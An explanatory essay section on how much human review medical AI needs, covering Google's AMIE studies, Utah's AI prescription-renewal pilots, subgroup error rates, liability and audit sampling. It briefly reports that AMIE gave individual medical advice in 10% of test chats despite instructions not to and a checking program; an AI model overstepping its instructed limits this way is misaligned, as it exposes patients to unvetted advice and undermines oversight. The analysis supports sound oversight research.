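In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested Google's AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients by text chat. They instructed AMIE to take the patient's history without giving any diagnosis or advice, then to draft a medical note and a message to the patient. An experienced doctor later read the transcript, edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career doctors, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted the same interviews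 under the same rules. The reviewing doctors did not know whether AMIE or a person had done each interview.

The right condition ended up at the top of the list in 81.7% of AMIE's scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the other group. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of AMIE's 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. For the early-career doctors, edits improved the diagnoses in 12. This matches the pattern in the table above, since a better draft leaves a reviewer less to correct.

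The figure of 13 may overstate the harm from reviewers' edits. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's wordy notes, for example by cutting the reasons for its list of diagnoses, and the graders may have penalized some of these cuts. Edits did less harm to treatment plans than to diagnoses. Reviewers also often added advice on when a patient needed more urgent care. Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

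Human review after a chat cannot undo what the AI has already told the patient. AMIE gave individual medical advice during the chat in 10% of scenarios, although the researchers had told it not to and a second AI program checked each reply.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with an AI called AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it if, for example, it put the patient at risk. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 in 100. The clinic had also excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint, and anyone who needed emergency care.

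AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Graders rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinicians who then saw the patients, though the clinicians had AMIE's transcript. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. A larger, nationwide randomised study is under way with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

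### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has an explicit plan for reducing review step by step. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that another company, Nolla Health, began using AI in October to prescribe eight acne creams and gels to new patients. The table shows the planned stages, based on Healthesystems' account of the Doctronic contract.

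| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out | A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out |
| 2 | Doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | A doctor reviews prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, afterwards |
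| 3 | Monthly review | A doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second stage differently, with the company sampling only 10% of cases. Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first stage.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the others. A second doctor reviewed those and usually thought there was already enough information. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations. If the second doctors were right, two-thirds of the first doctors' requests for more information were unnecessary.

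The reviews can still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary question delays a renewal, while a missed danger can put a patient in hospital. The doctors who agreed with the AI worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. These doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI gathered, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI asked everything it should have.

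The first stage is also too small to show that the AI is accurate enough to work alone. Suppose doctors checked one renewal for each of 250 patients and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the rate at which the careful reviewer in the example stops being useful. If the doctors caught only 45% of errors, the true rate could be well over 2%.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

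### Errors that an average hides

One argument for review is that an AI with a low average error rate can still have a dangerously high one on some kinds of cases. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. The software might do well on typical cells but fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease, where the right answer matters most.

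This is a good reason to review some patients, but not all of them. Suppose that 8 of the AI's 10 errors fall among 50 patients of a rare type, and the other 2 among the remaining 950. If the careful reviewer sees only the 50, they correct between three and four errors and add almost none, leaving between six and seven in total. Reviewing all 1,000 patients leaves 11 errors. The hospital gets a better result with a twentieth of the reviews, provided it knows who the 50 are. To identify them, an audit has to break down the AI's errors by type of patient.

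The AI can help by referring cases it is unsure about. Gitau describes a cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else. Most software would report only "plasma cell", but a better design would send the cell to a pathologist. This method can fail because models are often overconfident, and they may be most misleading about patients unlike those in their training data. The AI in the pathology experiment, for example, did badly on images from collections it was not trained on.

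Hospitals also need referral rules that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as the Boston clinic's exclusions and Utah's ban on controlled drugs. When a hospital starts using a tool, nobody knows which patients it will fail. This justifies checking every case until the hospital has measured the error rate, and again if the software or the patients change.

### Facts the AI never receives

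Doctronic's system works from pharmacy records and what patients tell it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record could add, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. Even an AI that reasons perfectly will wrongly renew a drug that a hospital stopped last week if its data don't include that decision.

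A doctor who reads only the AI's summary knows no more about the patient than the AI does. Checking every case therefore helps only if the reviewer has or can get information that the AI lacks, as a GP who has known the patient for years can. This kind of knowledge is probably part of why the Boston clinicians wrote more practical plans. A remote reviewer without it adds little, and giving the AI the medical record would do more good. The office decided to encourage patients to share their records but not to require it. One of its reasons was that doctors in ordinary practice often renew prescriptions from a queue with little individual review, so the human standard the AI has to meet is not very high.

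In Utah, clinicians contributed most clearly by reviewing the rules. The list of drugs was meant to exclude any that need routine laboratory monitoring. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring recent blood tests for some blood thinners and a diuretic. Removing a drug from the list protects every patient who takes it, whereas a doctor approving renewals one by one would have to notice the danger each time.

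### Patients' values

Some decisions have no error rate to compare, because the right choice depends on what the person wants. An AI may be right that chemotherapy would probably give a woman of 84 another four months, but she may prefer to spend her remaining time at home. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against guidelines will not find out what she prefers.

The need to understand a patient's preferences supports a conversation with a clinician before the decision. A clinician's signature afterwards does not serve the same purpose. An AI could also ask patients what matters to them, and *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea that clinicians can draw out unspoken preferences as a hypothesis rather than a finding. But a patient may still want to talk to a person about a choice that depends on their preferences. The argument for a conversation is much weaker when renewing a blood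 pressure tablet that the patient has already chosen to take, unless side effects have changed their mind.

### Someone to answer for mistakes

The most common defence of the doctor's signature is accountability, but the Utah scheme shows that a signature can do little to secure it. Every Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for claims about renewals. Michelle Mello of Stanford thinks the contract leaves the company's responsibility for injuries unclear, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

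Accountability does not require a doctor to read every case. If the company that controls the software has to compensate the patients it injures, patients have someone to hold responsible and the company has a reason to reduce errors. Making the reviewing doctor liable would turn them into a liability sink, blamed for the software's errors even where, as in the table, their review cannot improve on the software. Accountability therefore justifies clear liability and an easy way for patients to reach a clinician who can change the decision.

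### Noticing when the AI fails

Without human checks, nobody would know whether the AI was still accurate. Mello warns that once people have accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at first. The American College of Physicians (2026) has urged Utah's licensing board to push for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight.

Reviewing every case is a poor way to detect this kind of failure. For example, routine use did not reveal how inaccurate the first Epic sepsis model was, but a test by outsiders did. An audit that compares a random sample with an independent judgment works better, but the sample has to be large enough. Suppose Nolla's AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor checks 100 of them. If the error rate trebled from 1% to 3%, the doctor would expect to see three errors instead of one. If three or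 more errors triggered an alarm, the audit would miss the change in about four months out of ten, even if the doctor spotted every mistake in the sample. It would also give a false alarm about once a year while the rate was still 1%.

Checking more cases in the first months after each software update would shorten the delay. Counting the patients who come back with a side effect or a worsening condition would also shorten it, and this costs little and does not depend on a reviewer's judgment.
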